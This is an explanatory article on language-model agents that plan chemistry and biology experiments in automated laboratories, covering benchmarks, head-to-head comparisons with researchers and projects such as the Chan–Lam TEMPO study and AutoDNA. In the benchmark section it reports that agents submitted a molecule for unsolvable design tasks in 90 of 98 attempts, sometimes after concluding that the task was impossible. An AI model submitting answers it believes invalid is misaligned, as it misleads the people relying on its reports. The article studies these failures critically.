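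More running time doesn't remove any of these limits. In *Accelerated exploration of heterogeneous CO₂ hydrogenation catalysts*, a closed loop with eight variables took six weeks, with limited manual work, to make and test 144 catalysts for turning carbon dioxide into methanol. The average rate of methanol formation rose 12.6-fold between the first generation of catalysts and the fifth. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* describes a longer run, in which a robot spent 111 days growing retinal cells from stem cells and tested 143 of 200 million possible conditions. Throughout both runs, the software chose values only for the variables it had been given at the start.

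### Is this what chemists are paid for?

One could object that requiring open-ended planning is too much to ask, because many chemists are employed to do exactly this kind of search. Process chemists, for instance, spend much of their time finding conditions under which a known reaction works well enough to manufacture a drug. Industry is clearly interested. The Eastman Chemical Company supported the Flex-Cat research, and two of its employees are among the authors. Wagner and colleagues include chemists from the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, and *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* (Sin, Chau and colleagues, 2025) has several authors from the process chemistry department at Roche.

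The objection is right that routine optimisation can be significant. A company that wants more of the linear aldehyde would pay for a catalyst that delivers it, whether or not the search was creative. Some of these projects probably also meet the 80-hour threshold. Rapp and colleagues estimate that people using standard methods would need 6 to 12 months for experiments like SAMPLE's. That estimate may overstate the machine's advantage, because they also note that for some assays a laboratory with screening equipment could test all 1,352 enzymes.

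It does less well on "end to end". A paid optimisation project starts with a request, which a chemist has to turn into a list of ingredients and a reliable measurement. It ends with someone checking the best result and explaining it to whoever asked. Flex-Cat's researchers did the work at both the start and the end themselves.

Suppose, though, that a customer's request happens to fit the laboratory perfectly. She wants the linear aldehyde from propylene, the 16 ligands are already loaded, and the analysis already works. The middle reading allows engineers to have built all of this beforehand, so the only human input left is naming the goal. This is the best case for the objection, and if one of the 16 ligands is good enough, the search really is most of the job. (Young's question would still have a technical problem with a system that relies on a Gaussian process, because he asked about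 a neural net and a Gaussian process isn't one.)

If none of the 16 is good enough, the customer still lacks the better catalyst she was paying for, and the difficult part of the project is still ahead. A chemist would now order different ligands, suspect an impurity in the propylene, or tell her that the target is unrealistic. Bayesian optimisation can at least help to recognise this situation. If she needs a yield of 80 and no untried condition scores above 60, the model's estimated chance of success is very low for each one, and the software could stop and report that. Deciding what to add to the list takes knowledge from outside the data, which developers now hope language models can supply.

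## Open-ended experimental planning by language models

When all 16 ligands a chemist has tried have failed, a language model can suggest another. It can also change the plan itself after a disappointing result, perhaps by switching to a different reaction.

Two early systems set the pattern for later ones. ChemCrow connected GPT-4 to 18 expert-designed tools for organic synthesis, drug discovery and materials design. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits it with pioneering the chemistry agent. Coscientist (2023), which also ran on GPT-4, broke a goal into steps, looked up the documentation for the laboratory's hardware and sent commands to it.

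When developers say that an AI "planned" an experiment, they may mean that it translated an experiment a chemist had specified into machine commands, chose the next experiment to pursue a goal someone gave it, or chose the research question itself, such as whether a particular coupling reaction is worth improving. A system can be good at one of these and poor at the others. The evidence is by far the strongest for translation.

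### One request, from the goal to the second plan

Suppose the chemist with the 20% yield asks an agent to improve her coupling using whatever is in stock. The agent searches the literature and finds that boron fragments like hers break down in hot, strongly basic mixtures. It proposes a milder base and a ligand that works at lower temperatures, neither of which was on her list. Then it drafts a protocol that includes two wells for comparison, one repeating the published recipe and one with no catalyst.

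The next step is to calculate the quantities. Suppose each well holds 200 microlitres and starts with 20 micromoles of the bromine fragment. The recipe uses 1.5 times as much of the boron fragment (30 micromoles), twice as much base (40) and 5% as much catalyst (1). If the stock solutions contain 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.02 moles per litre respectively, the machine has to add 50 microlitres of each, which fills the well.

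The agent also plans to test a tenth as much catalyst, which would take only 5 microlitres of stock. If the liquid handler is unreliable below 10 microlitres, the plan has to include a tenfold dilution of the stock, so that the handler dispenses 50 microlitres instead. The agent then writes the machine file, which lists the source, destination, volume and order of each transfer. The equipment runs the file and returns a table of LC-MS peaks. The milder base has raised the yield to 40%, but one well shows no peaks. The agent's second plan might repeat that well, in case the pipette missed it, and test two more mild bases.

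Real agents have handled some of these steps well and others badly. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent planning light-driven reactions in a flow reactor. The operator's table allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the lamp had only five settings. The agent learned this by querying the equipment and restricted its plan to those five.

GPT-5.1 did worse on quantities in a catalysis experiment that Yeow, Xiao and colleagues reported in July 2026 in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*. The model had to add platinum from a solution of chloroplatinic acid, which is only about 40% platinum by mass. It counted the acid's entire mass as platinum, although the formula was in its instructions, so its samples contained less than half the platinum it had calculated. When the researchers restarted the model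 from scratch, it made the same mistake in most of the runs where it attempted the calculation.

### Translating an experiment into commands

*From Knowledge to Action* (2026) describes a team at a 2025 hackathon that asked an agent, in one sentence, to improve a liquid handler's accuracy in 60 trials. The agent set up a campaign with six adjustable settings, including dispensing speed and delay times, and the equipment ran all 60 trials without anyone writing a script. The platform already had the workflows, and Bayesian optimisation guided the choice of trials, so the language model mainly had to translate the request into a campaign the platform could already run.

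AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, writes hardware-ready laboratory protocols and corrects its own drafts, but a person must verify each protocol before it runs. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey with its own autonomy scale, therefore does not rate AutoLabs at Level 3. On that scale, human monitoring and an emergency stop needn't lower a system's level, but required approval before routine experiments does. This rule is stricter than counting interventions, because an approval that changes nothing would not count as one.

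Crucible, the benchmark built by Liu, Li and colleagues, can be used to compare translation with other kinds of planning. It has 1,078 tasks drawn from published datasets and gives agents 75 chemistry tools. Automatic graders check what each agent submits, such as a protocol or a synthesis route. Agents run no physical experiments. They can test their liquid-handling protocols in simulators, and optimisation tasks return yields that chemists had already measured.

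GLM-5.3 had the best overall score of the 14 models, 0.545 out of 1. Without tools it scored 0.239. The tests did not include the flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best available agents might do better. The scores for planning tasks were:

| Task | Lowest and highest score among the 14 models | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a written procedure into a structured protocol | 0.63 to 0.72 | 0.70 |
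| Propose reagents, solvents and a temperature | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Find a route to a molecule from purchasable materials | 0.03 to 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Predict a reaction's yield to within 10 percentage points | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Find high-yield conditions within a budget of experiments | 0.20 to 0.46 | 0.33 |

Models score much higher on translation, though part of the gap comes from how the tasks are scored. Protocols earn partial credit, but a synthesis route that would work earns nothing unless it matches the one in the original patent. A score of 0.7 also leaves a risk of failed experiments in an unattended laboratory, because one wrong amount or missing step can spoil a reaction.

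Many failures had nothing to do with operating the software. In one task, GLM-5.3 considered whether an additive might poison the palladium catalyst, dismissed the idea as speculative and predicted a yield of 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%. Seven of the molecular design tasks had no solution, and the right response was to report that. The agents submitted a molecule anyway in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that the constraints were impossible to meet.

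### Choosing the next experiment

For optimisation, Crucible compares an agent with random guessing:

score = (y − r) / (m − r)

The score is (y − r)/(m − r), where y is the best yield the agent found, r is the best yield expected from random search with the same number of experiments, and m is the best yield in the search space. If the agent reaches 70%, random search would be expected to reach 60% and the best conditions give 90%, the score is 10/30, or 0.33, which is also GLM-5.3's average score.

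Some of these tasks are Suzuki couplings, and they show how chemical knowledge can mislead an agent. Triphenylphosphine, a simple ligand, gave the highest average yield in most of them. The three best models overall started with the ligands XPhos or SPhos and rarely tested triphenylphosphine. They did worse on average than most of the weaker models on these couplings.

An agent that starts with the wrong ligand can still recover if it learns from the results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu, in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025), tested for such learning by shuffling the results, so that one experiment's outcome might be attached to another. This should have hurt the performance of an agent that was using the data. The open-source models they tested did equally well with true and shuffled results, which suggests that the models were relying on prior knowledge. Classical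 methods, including Gaussian processes, consistently beat these models. The tasks were in genetics and molecular property discovery, and the models were not the strongest of their time.

Newer reasoning models seem to do better. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested five, including GPT-5, on a hydrogen-production problem and a simulated game of pétanque. Hybrids of a language model and Bayesian optimisation beat Bayesian optimisation alone. Without an optimiser, the models did best when they chose one experiment at a time, so they could reason about each result before choosing the next.

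### Four researchers against GPT-5.1

Several of the same researchers at the University of Liverpool then ran the July 2026 comparison in a real laboratory. As in the experiment by Burger and colleagues, the goal was to produce hydrogen from water using light, and a mobile robot carried the vials. Each vial could contain up to ten of 25 ingredients (13 liquids and 12 powders).

GPT-5.1 chose the first 23 batches of 16 vials, or 368 experiments. After batch 20, the researchers shortened the illumination from 60 minutes to 15, because the best mixtures were producing more hydrogen than the detector could measure accurately. The history then split. Four researchers chose one set of ten further batches, and GPT-5.1 chose ten in each of two separate runs. Each side therefore had 160 experiments and the same starting data. Afterwards Yeow and colleagues made the best mixture from each run 15 times:

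| Who chose the last 160 experiments | Average hydrogen production (micromoles per hour) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 126 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1, better run | 117 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1, other run | 103 | 15 |

The researchers won, but their lead of 9 over the better run could be due to chance. The standard error of that difference is √(8²/15 + 17²/15), or about 4.9, so the lead is less than two standard errors. Their lead over the other run is more than five standard errors. With only one human team, the experiment also can't show how much of the result was due to these particular people. The researchers also started with the results of 368 experiments that the model had chosen. The model had already found that a detergent called SDS greatly improved one of the catalysts, and the researchers' first hypothesis was that it would help the other three related catalysts too.

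The human team searched more widely, testing 88 different mixtures compared with 75 and 64 in the model's runs. The instructions may explain part of this difference, because they told the model to set aside some experiments for repeats. But the model also made mistakes that the instructions don't explain. One early batch was an exact copy of the one before. Late in the better run, the model went back to the recipe that had worked best under 60 minutes of light, with 0.5 millilitres of platinum solution instead of 1.25, which affected all the remaining batches. The researchers rolled the run back and gave the model a new prompt for the last four batches, but it used 0.5 millilitres again in two of them. In the other run, the model's data analysis failed in four of the ten batches and people had to restart it. Both the new prompt and the restarts count as interventions.

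The researchers made much of their progress by raising the amount of platinum solution from 0.5 millilitres to between 1.5 and 2. The model's early error, which more than doubled its estimate of the platinum in its samples, may also have made it less likely to try this.

The restarts also tested how well the model could find relevant literature. The researchers ran the first batch 20 times with ten files of background material and 20 times without. The model used one especially useful paper on these catalysts in every run with the files, but found it in only 5 of the 20 runs where it had to search by itself. SDS appeared in 14 of the 20 plans with the files and in 4 of the 20 without.

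More encouragingly, the restarts show that GPT-5.1 was responding to the campaign's history, unlike the models that Gupta and colleagues tested. Before any experiments, only 15 of 320 proposed mixtures combined SDS, platinum, vitamin C and one of the four related catalysts, the type of recipe that later proved best. When the researchers restarted the model 20 times after batch 23, 200 of 320 did. This test is less clean than shuffling, because the history included the model's own earlier hypotheses as well as the measurements.

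The researchers logged 34.65 person-hours of planning for their 160 experiments. Möller and colleagues put the agent's reasoning time at about one hour, with twice the experimental throughput. Many employers would accept a slightly worse catalyst to save most of a working week. The log also shows that it is hard to reach 80 hours of labour through planning alone. This campaign took less than half that, and a robot did most of the physical work.

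### Agents that supervise an optimiser

Möller and colleagues conclude from such results that language models and Bayesian optimisation should divide the work. Their agent, La Agente Óptima, turns a request into a program that runs the routine optimisation loop, and steps in when something needs interpreting or the campaign has to change. *AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts* (2026) describes a similar division, in which statistical models predict how well each catalyst will perform and language models help to rank the candidates and decide how adventurous the search should be.

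Óptima's first physical test was to find a mixture of ethanol and SDS that forms droplets with a contact angle of 65 degrees. The contact angle is the angle at which a droplet's edge meets the surface beneath it, and a lower angle means the liquid spreads more. The original program made the bad mistake of recording every failed experiment as 180 degrees. When the optimiser suggested a mixture with 60% ethanol, which was more than the equipment could prepare, the program gave that mixture the worst possible score. The optimiser's next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol.

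Later, two mixtures close to the best so far were also assigned an angle of 180 degrees, because a light had shifted slightly and the camera software couldn't find the droplet's outline. The experimentalist worked out the cause but didn't tell the agent. When the agent reviewed the results, it still recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing data. With the operator's approval, it started a new search from the 18 valid results. The campaign's best angle was 67.8 degrees. The agent concluded that 65 probably couldn't be reached with these two ingredients and recommended changing them.

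The second test was the flow-reactor project with the five-setting lamp. A chemist supplied the available ingredients and the search space, and asked for a good yield under environmentally friendly conditions. The agent devised a "green score" that penalised heavy use of catalyst, reagents and light. After 20 experiments the operator asked it to optimise for yield alone, and it started a new search using the earlier results. The yield rose from 30% in the best of the six starting experiments to 58.8% after 23 experiments.

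A campaign directed by people on the same equipment reached 70.9% after 50 experiments, and 63.9% by the time it had spent as much on materials as the agent had. The agent's yield was therefore lower even at equal spending on materials, although its best conditions used less reagent. The campaign lasted five days and eight hours, but the equipment was busy for only 34 of those hours. The operator sent the agent 69 messages. Some of these were interventions, including the change of goal, so the project meets the limit on human help under the lenient reading but not under the middle one.

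Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, gave an agent more freedom within a narrower task. The reaction uses an oxidant to join two identical molecules into an orange-type dye. Given the target reaction and the oxidants in stock, the agent proposed a screen of six oxidants at four strengths, plus four controls. Chemists reviewed the design. A researcher then approved a measurement method, a set of wells and a maximum number of LC-MS injections, and within those limits the agent didn't need permission for each measurement. At one point it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

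The agent correctly found that potassium permanganate worked best. But the researcher had told it to measure every well, so the live run didn't test its ability to choose which ones to measure. The team tested that later by replaying the stored data. The agent reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 injections if the 28 wells were measured in random order. That is a real improvement, but all 28 reactions were already on the plate, so the agent only had to choose what to measure next. Designing a second plate based on the results of the first would be harder.

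### Choosing the research question

There is much less evidence about whether language models can choose good research questions. *Co-Intelligent Design of Catalysis Research with Large Language Models*, a 2025 viewpoint, describes a conversation in which ChatGPT-4o made a major contribution to defining a catalysis project, though with some relevant flaws. A chemist can judge from a conversation whether a proposal sounds reasonable, but not whether the project would have been worth the money.

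A materials science paper, *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026), comes closer. Its system, SynAgent, proposed hypotheses about how to make a material and alternated between experiments meant to support them and experiments meant to refute them. The refutations led to the campaign's two largest advances. However, the language model itself decided which hypotheses had survived, and the paper recommends that people or specialised agents review such judgements.

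A benchmark can ask a model for hypotheses but limit how it tests them. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on chemical kinetics, models suggest possible reaction mechanisms and then propose experiments to tell them apart. They can set only the starting concentrations of the reactants, catalyst and product, so they can't test whether temperature matters.

For the milestone, the person making the request chooses the overall question, and the system has to come up with smaller ones along the way, such as whether the search space contains anything good enough. Óptima handled one of these in a purely computational search for porous materials that separate xenon from krypton, where only 420 of its 2,800 candidate combinations were valid. The agent noticed this, rebuilt the list from parts that could fit together and kept its earlier successes as evidence. It made the same kind of decision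 when it advised changing the ingredients in the droplet experiment, but that campaign ended before anyone gave it new ones to try.

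## The longest projects AI has planned in a real laboratory

Molecule.one had worked on a longer project with OpenAI before it announced its 31-day project with Gemini 4. The two companies sent their first prompt on 4 March 2026 and shared a result with outside chemists on 4 June. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 proposed experiments and interpreted the results. Molecule.one's system, Maria, turned the chosen plans into detailed instructions, ran them in the company's high-throughput laboratory and processed the raw measurements. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that the two systems improved Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that drug chemists use to bond carbon to nitrogen.

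Chan–Lam coupling uses copper to join a boronic acid (a fragment carrying boron, as in the Suzuki coupling) to a molecule with a nitrogen–hydrogen bond. It is cheap and works under mild conditions, but gives low yields with primary sulfonamides. The low yields matter because the sulfonamide group appears in many medicines, including cancer drugs, antimicrobials and diuretics.

In the project's preprint, *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the low yields. Sulfonamides don't readily donate electrons to form the new bond, and the boronic acid tends to break down before it can couple. The breakdown is harder to prevent because the reaction needs an oxidant, normally oxygen from the air, to return the copper to its active form after it makes each molecule of product. But oxidation can also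 turn the boronic acid into a phenol, which then uses up more of the boronic acid. An extra oxidant could therefore raise or lower the yield.

### How the model arrived at TEMPO

The chemists asked GPT-5.4 whether some general strategy could improve some class of reaction. Stan Jastrzębski explains in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that his team at Molecule.one deliberately set the broad goal of improving Chan–Lam coupling for large-scale manufacturing. The model generated thousands of proposals and ranked them by criteria such as novelty and tractability.

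OpenAI later published *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, an edited summary of the model's reasoning behind the successful proposal. The summary marks the points where people redirected the work.

GPT-5.4 first considered environmentally friendlier solvents, then boric acid as a way to speed up the reaction. It initially avoided sulfonamides because it expected their products to be hard to identify. It dropped this objection after finding *Data Science-Driven Discovery of Optimal Conditions and a Condition-Selection Model* (Gandhi, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a study of 3,904 couplings of primary sulfonamides. A primary sulfonamide can couple once or twice, and the model noted that the two products have different masses, so a mass spectrometer can tell them apart. This happened before any steering, which supports OpenAI's claim that the model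 chose sulfonamides independently. But its plan at this stage was to test boric acid and fluoride salts.

Chemists read the highest-ranked proposals and suggested that the model keep the sulfonamides and explore different reaction conditions. The model then worked through nine plans involving ligands, copper salts, oxidants and other variables. Three included TEMPO, a mild, shelf-stable oxidant. The model's output described TEMPO as "an uncertain mechanistic probe", meaning that adding it might reveal how the reaction works, whether or not the yield improved. The ninth plan, which left out TEMPO, tested whether oxidants could help when there was very little copper.

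The chemists' second suggestion was to keep the structure of that plan and refine small design choices. While doing so, GPT-5.4 removed hydrogen peroxide and Oxone, two strong oxidants that could cause practical trouble. It also added TEMPO, the compound behind the project's main result, as a late, minor change. Without the chemists' first suggestion, GPT-5.4 might never have considered oxidants in this line of reasoning, although some of the thousands of other proposals might have included them.

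### Two cycles and 10,080 reactions

Chemists chose four proposals to test in the laboratory. OpenAI considers the one with TEMPO, labelled OAI-M1-03, the most promising. According to OpenAI, two of the others also held up in experiments and one failed, though analysis of all three was still going on in June.

Maria turned the TEMPO proposal into a grid of experiments that differed a lot from the plan in the reasoning summary. The plan called for 500 pairs of starting materials under 10 conditions, mostly with 1% copper (one copper atom per hundred sulfonamide molecules), in a mixture of DMSO and water. The laboratory ran 96 pairs under 53 conditions, with 10 to 40% copper and different solvents.

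OpenAI describes the human corrections to the grid as slight. The largest was to avoid DMSO, because chemists feared it would react with the stronger oxidants. The model had identified part of this problem and dropped hydrogen peroxide because it might oxidise the DMSO. With a different solvent, the laboratory could test hydrogen peroxide after all.

OpenAI doesn't explain who or what made the other changes, and at least one may have been important. A late draft of the plan called for one TEMPO molecule for every five sulfonamide molecules. The first cycle used one for every sulfonamide molecule, and the best mixture in the second cycle used two. Yields generally rose with the amount of TEMPO, so the smaller amount in the draft would probably have shown a weaker effect.

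The 96 pairs came from combining 12 sulfonamides with 8 boronic acids. Testing each pair under 53 conditions took 5,088 reactions of about 29 microlitres each, or roughly half a drop. The laboratory compared ten oxidants, and only TEMPO clearly raised the average yield. GPT-5.4 then analysed the results and proposed a second cycle of 52 conditions, or 4,992 reactions, which varied the amounts of TEMPO and copper, among other things. The second cycle also tested chemical relatives of TEMPO, one of which, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked about as well and costs much less.

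| | Average estimated yield | Reactions with a yield above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| First cycle, no added oxidant | 12.2% | 9.9% |
| First cycle, TEMPO | 19.6% | 26.6% |
| Second cycle, no added oxidant | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Second cycle, best TEMPO mixture | 25.2% | 37.5% |

The last two percentages correspond to 15 and 36 of the 96 pairs, so 21 more pairs reached a yield that a drug chemist might find usable.

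GPT-5.4 had predicted that NMO and benzoquinone, two other mild oxidants, would raise yields by restoring the copper. In the first cycle, NMO made little difference and benzoquinone substantially lowered the yield. This wasn't an exact test, because the prediction was about reactions with 1% copper. TEMPO may also work for a different reason. Rzymkowski and colleagues suggested that it protects the boronic acid, after finding that it reduced the estimated yield of the acid's oxidation products from 37.3% to 30.2%.

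Jastrzębski calls the discovery "engineered serendipity". He thinks the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and missed it if the laboratory had had capacity for fewer experiments. A laboratory that runs 5,000 reactions per cycle has room to test doubtful ideas, so the model had to propose TEMPO without needing to predict its effect correctly.

Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand for 14 pairs, with and without TEMPO, using about 560 times as much material. For the first four pairs, they purified the products and confirmed their identity by NMR. The best yield rose from 36% to 99% with TEMPO, while the yield for one pair fell from 49% to 42%. Nine of the boronic acids in the other ten pairs were new to the project. TEMPO increased the amount of product in eight of these ten pairs, but one pair produced less than a quarter as much with TEMPO as without it. Overall, TEMPO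 helped in 11 of the 14 pairs and more than doubled the amount of product in eight.

### What people did

Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, described the division of work to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. Together with the accounts from OpenAI and Jastrzębski, it gives this list:

| Stage | GPT-5.4 and Maria | People |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Chose sulfonamides as the target | Chose the reaction classes and wrote the prompts |
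| Developing proposals | Wrote and ranked thousands | Wrote the grading prompts, read the highest-ranked proposals, chose which to continue and suggested new directions |
| Choosing experiments | Supplied the ranking | Chose four proposals and gave the final go-ahead |
| Designing the reactions | Produced the experimental grids and laboratory instructions | Corrected details, including the DMSO |
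| Running them | Ran 10,080 reactions | Prepared reagents and consumables and helped with basic laboratory operations |
| Interpreting the data | Estimated yields, analysed the results and proposed the second cycle | Reviewed the plan for the second cycle |
| Checking and reporting | | Repeated 14 pairs by hand and wrote the paper |

Preparing reagents is close to restocking. Suggesting new directions, choosing the four proposals and replacing the DMSO were interventions, so the project exceeds the middle reading's limit on human help. The lenient reading allows all of them. The reactions done by hand are harder to classify, but if we treat them as an outside check on a result the system had already delivered, the project meets the lenient reading.

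The project almost certainly took more than 80 hours of labour, although nobody seems to have estimated the figure in advance. The study by Gandhi and colleagues has nine authors, even though it involved well under half as many reactions. OpenAI compares the project to the work of a chemist who does three reactions a day for a decade, but that comparison is less useful because it counts every reaction as if someone had set it up by hand.

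The three months are also weak evidence of how long the equipment can run unattended. In October 2025 Molecule.one was running 12,000 reactions a week. At that rate, both cycles together would have taken less than a week.

### How strong the chemistry is

OpenAI acknowledges that the project doesn't show that AI can run a chemistry research programme by itself. It calls human judgement essential and notes that the work depended on a specialised laboratory. It also doesn't claim that the method will work for other couplings, other types of starting material or manufacturing. Jastrzębski credits the system with more autonomy than OpenAI does, writing that it "operated largely autonomously", which is hard to reconcile with the right-hand column of the table. But he also finds the model's chemical reasoning sometimes unclear or simplistic.

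Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint, and Byrski reports that they found it novel enough to publish. The preprint thanks four people for feedback, including Abigail Doyle, a senior author of the 2025 sulfonamide study, and Patrick Lam, one of the two chemists the reaction is named after. Another of the four, Timothy Cernak of the University of Michigan, praised the reaction's "exceptionally mild conditions" and the range of starting materials it works on. In that comment, which OpenAI published in its announcement, he endorsed the chemistry and the combination of AI with high-throughput experimentation, but he didn't address how much the system could have done without its chemists.

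The use of TEMPO is only partly new. Lam's group tried it in their early work on the reaction and found that it only occasionally did better than oxygen. Rzymkowski and colleagues found just two later studies that deliberately used it. Their contribution was to test it widely and show that it helps with primary sulfonamides.

A bigger weakness is that the yields in the table are relative to the team's own mixtures without an added oxidant. According to the reasoning summary, Gandhi and colleagues had favoured other solvents: 1,2-dichloroethane for screening and a mixture of ethanol and water for larger preparations. Neither the first cycle nor the reactions run by hand used these solvents. A chemist who needs a particular sulfonamide therefore still doesn't know whether adding TEMPO beats the best published method.

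OpenAI calls independent replication the next and stronger test. Another laboratory could repeat the larger reactions from the published procedures, but it would first have to determine how much TEMPO to use. For ten of the pairs, the preprint gives two TEMPO molecules per sulfonamide molecule, while the supporting information gives one. The small-scale results are harder to check. The supporting information omits the method for converting instrument signals into yields because it is confidential, and Byrski told Buntz there was no plan to release the raw data from those reactions.

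### A larger search with a narrower question

OpenAI had already worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a reaction mixture instead of in living cells. The mixture has many components, including DNA that encodes the protein, and changing their amounts gives a very large number of recipes. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the paper on the project, presents this as a suitable and challenging test for an autonomous laboratory. GPT-5 designed the experiments and Ginkgo's robots carried them out.

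Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 recipes in two months and cut the cost of making the protein by about 40% from the previous record, set by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Nature's *Will self-driving robot labs replace biologists?* gives the same saving, but with more than 30,000 conditions tested over six months. By either count, the search was over three times as large as the Chan–Lam one. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal" and thinks such laboratories could help get medicines to patients sooner.

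GPT-5 had less to decide than GPT-5.4 did. People had set the goal (cheaper protein) and chosen the ingredients, so the task resembled the closed-loop searches that Bayesian optimisation handles. Partway through, the team intervened by giving the model new reagents, which expanded the search space. The model tried to use as many of them as it could. According to Nature, the system also included human overseers, and the robots automated simple tasks such as moving liquids.

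The project is stronger on the value of its result, because companies that make proteins this way would pay for a 40% saving if it holds for the proteins they want.

### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, needed the least human help of the three. Wu, Wang and colleagues described it in a July 2025 preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, and published the work in *Nature* in November 2026. A person types a short request, and several AI agents divide up the work, including searching the literature, choosing reagents, designing the protocol, writing code for the instruments and analysing the results.

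The main engineering problem was getting the agents to use more than 20 types of instrument, each with its own commands. According to ITHome's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, the developers divided each instrument's functions into small services, each with a description in ordinary language and a standard way to call it from code. An agent can combine these services without knowing how a particular model of instrument works. A separate scheduling system checks the code, tracks which instruments are free and lets several experiments share them.

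In its longest reported demonstration, AutoDNA converted data into DNA's four letters, made the DNA, stored it, sequenced it and decoded the result. Wataru Nakamura (2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that this took 11,382 instrument operations and recovered the data without errors. People restocked reagents and consumables and maintained the equipment, which is all the human help that the middle reading allows.

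Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) also reports that the system matched experts' yields in making DNA with enzymes, ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster, and correctly identified a cancer mutation that doctors had already detected. Haibo Chen, one of the developers, contrasts AutoDNA with laboratories where experts configure the instruments and AI handles a single part of the process. Milad Abolhasani, whose group built Flex-Cat and who wasn't involved in AutoDNA, called the system remarkable for its autonomy and how easily it integrates different equipment.

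It is harder to say what the longest run was worth. One of the messages AutoDNA stored was a 46-character quotation, which would need only 184 DNA letters in the simplest code, at four letters per character. Storing it was a good test of whether the machines could work together, but few customers would pay for it. Customers would pay for a cancer mutation test, but that demonstration involved much less work, and a technician can normally do such a test in far less than 80 hours.

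The 11,382 operations would take a technician 80 hours at an average of about 25 seconds each. That is plausible, but a technician would also have machines for making and reading DNA, and might need far fewer steps. Nakamura adds that AutoDNA demonstrated specific experiments on equipment prepared for them, and that this doesn't mean it could take on any research project.

### The three projects against the five conditions

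| Condition | Chan–Lam coupling | Cell-free protein synthesis | AutoDNA's data storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model controls the equipment | Mostly, with people helping in the laboratory | Yes for the tasks that robots performed | Yes |
| It covers every stage | Mostly, though people redirected the planning | Partly, because people supplied the ingredients and the goal was narrow | Yes, for a type of experiment the laboratory was built to run |
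| At least 80 hours of labour | Almost certainly | Very likely | Possibly |
| A result someone would pay for | Yes, if other laboratories can reproduce it | Yes | Doubtful |
| Limit on human help | Lenient | Probably lenient | Middle, by the developers' account |

None of the three projects meets every condition of the middle reading. The Chan–Lam project had the most open question and produced a useful answer, but people made several of the decisions that led to it. AutoDNA needed people only for restocking and maintenance, but its goal and method were much more familiar.

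Some of this difference comes from the tasks. AutoDNA can check its own success by seeing whether the message it decodes from DNA matches the original. A proposal to improve Chan–Lam coupling can't be checked this way before the experiments run, so someone has to judge whether it is worth running thousands of reactions to test it.

But the chemists may also have been more involved than necessary. OpenAI had them select and review experiments partly as a safety measure, so their involvement doesn't prove that the model would have failed without them. By OpenAI's account, three of the four proposals they picked held up, and all four came from the small group the model had ranked highest. Perhaps the model's first four choices would have done just as well. But the chemists may have rejected many bad ideas from that group, and OpenAI reports experiments only on the four they picked.

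A direct test would be to run four proposals that the model chooses by itself alongside four that chemists choose from the same list. If each needed as many reactions as the TEMPO project, all eight would take Molecule.one's laboratory about seven weeks at its 2025 pace.

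## Handling materials and unfamiliar equipment with robots

Molecule.one can run 12,000 reactions a week partly because the reactions are physically so alike, each a tiny volume of liquid in a well. If GPT-5.4 had proposed a reaction that needed a sticky powder in every well, or a product that had to be collected as crystals on a filter, the laboratory would probably have needed new equipment or a chemist to do the work by hand. Engineers need much longer to change what the machines can do than the few seconds a language model needs to change its plan. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this lack of flexibility the bottleneck for scaling up discovery, because self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures that people built them for.

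### What machines can handle

Liquids are the easiest materials for robots to handle. Liquid handlers routinely dispense thin, particle-free liquids. But thick liquids cling to the pipette tip, and volatile solvents drip from it. The particles in a suspension sink, so the last well gets a different mixture from the first. A chemist compensates by pipetting slowly or swirling the bottle before each draw, and a machine can do the same if someone has programmed it to.

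Powders are much harder to dispense than liquids because they don't all flow. Some clump in damp air, and others pick up a static charge and stick to the container. Commercial dispensers can weigh free-flowing powders by the milligram, but a person often still has to weigh the others by hand. Chemists usually get around this by dissolving the solid once and having the machine dispense the solution. In the coupling project, each well needs 1 micromole of catalyst. For palladium acetate, a common source of palladium, that is about 0.22 milligrams, which would be tedious to weigh out 96 times. But someone still has to weigh the larger batch for the stock solution, and the method fails for solids that won't dissolve. Many of the bases used in Suzuki couplings barely dissolve in organic solvents.

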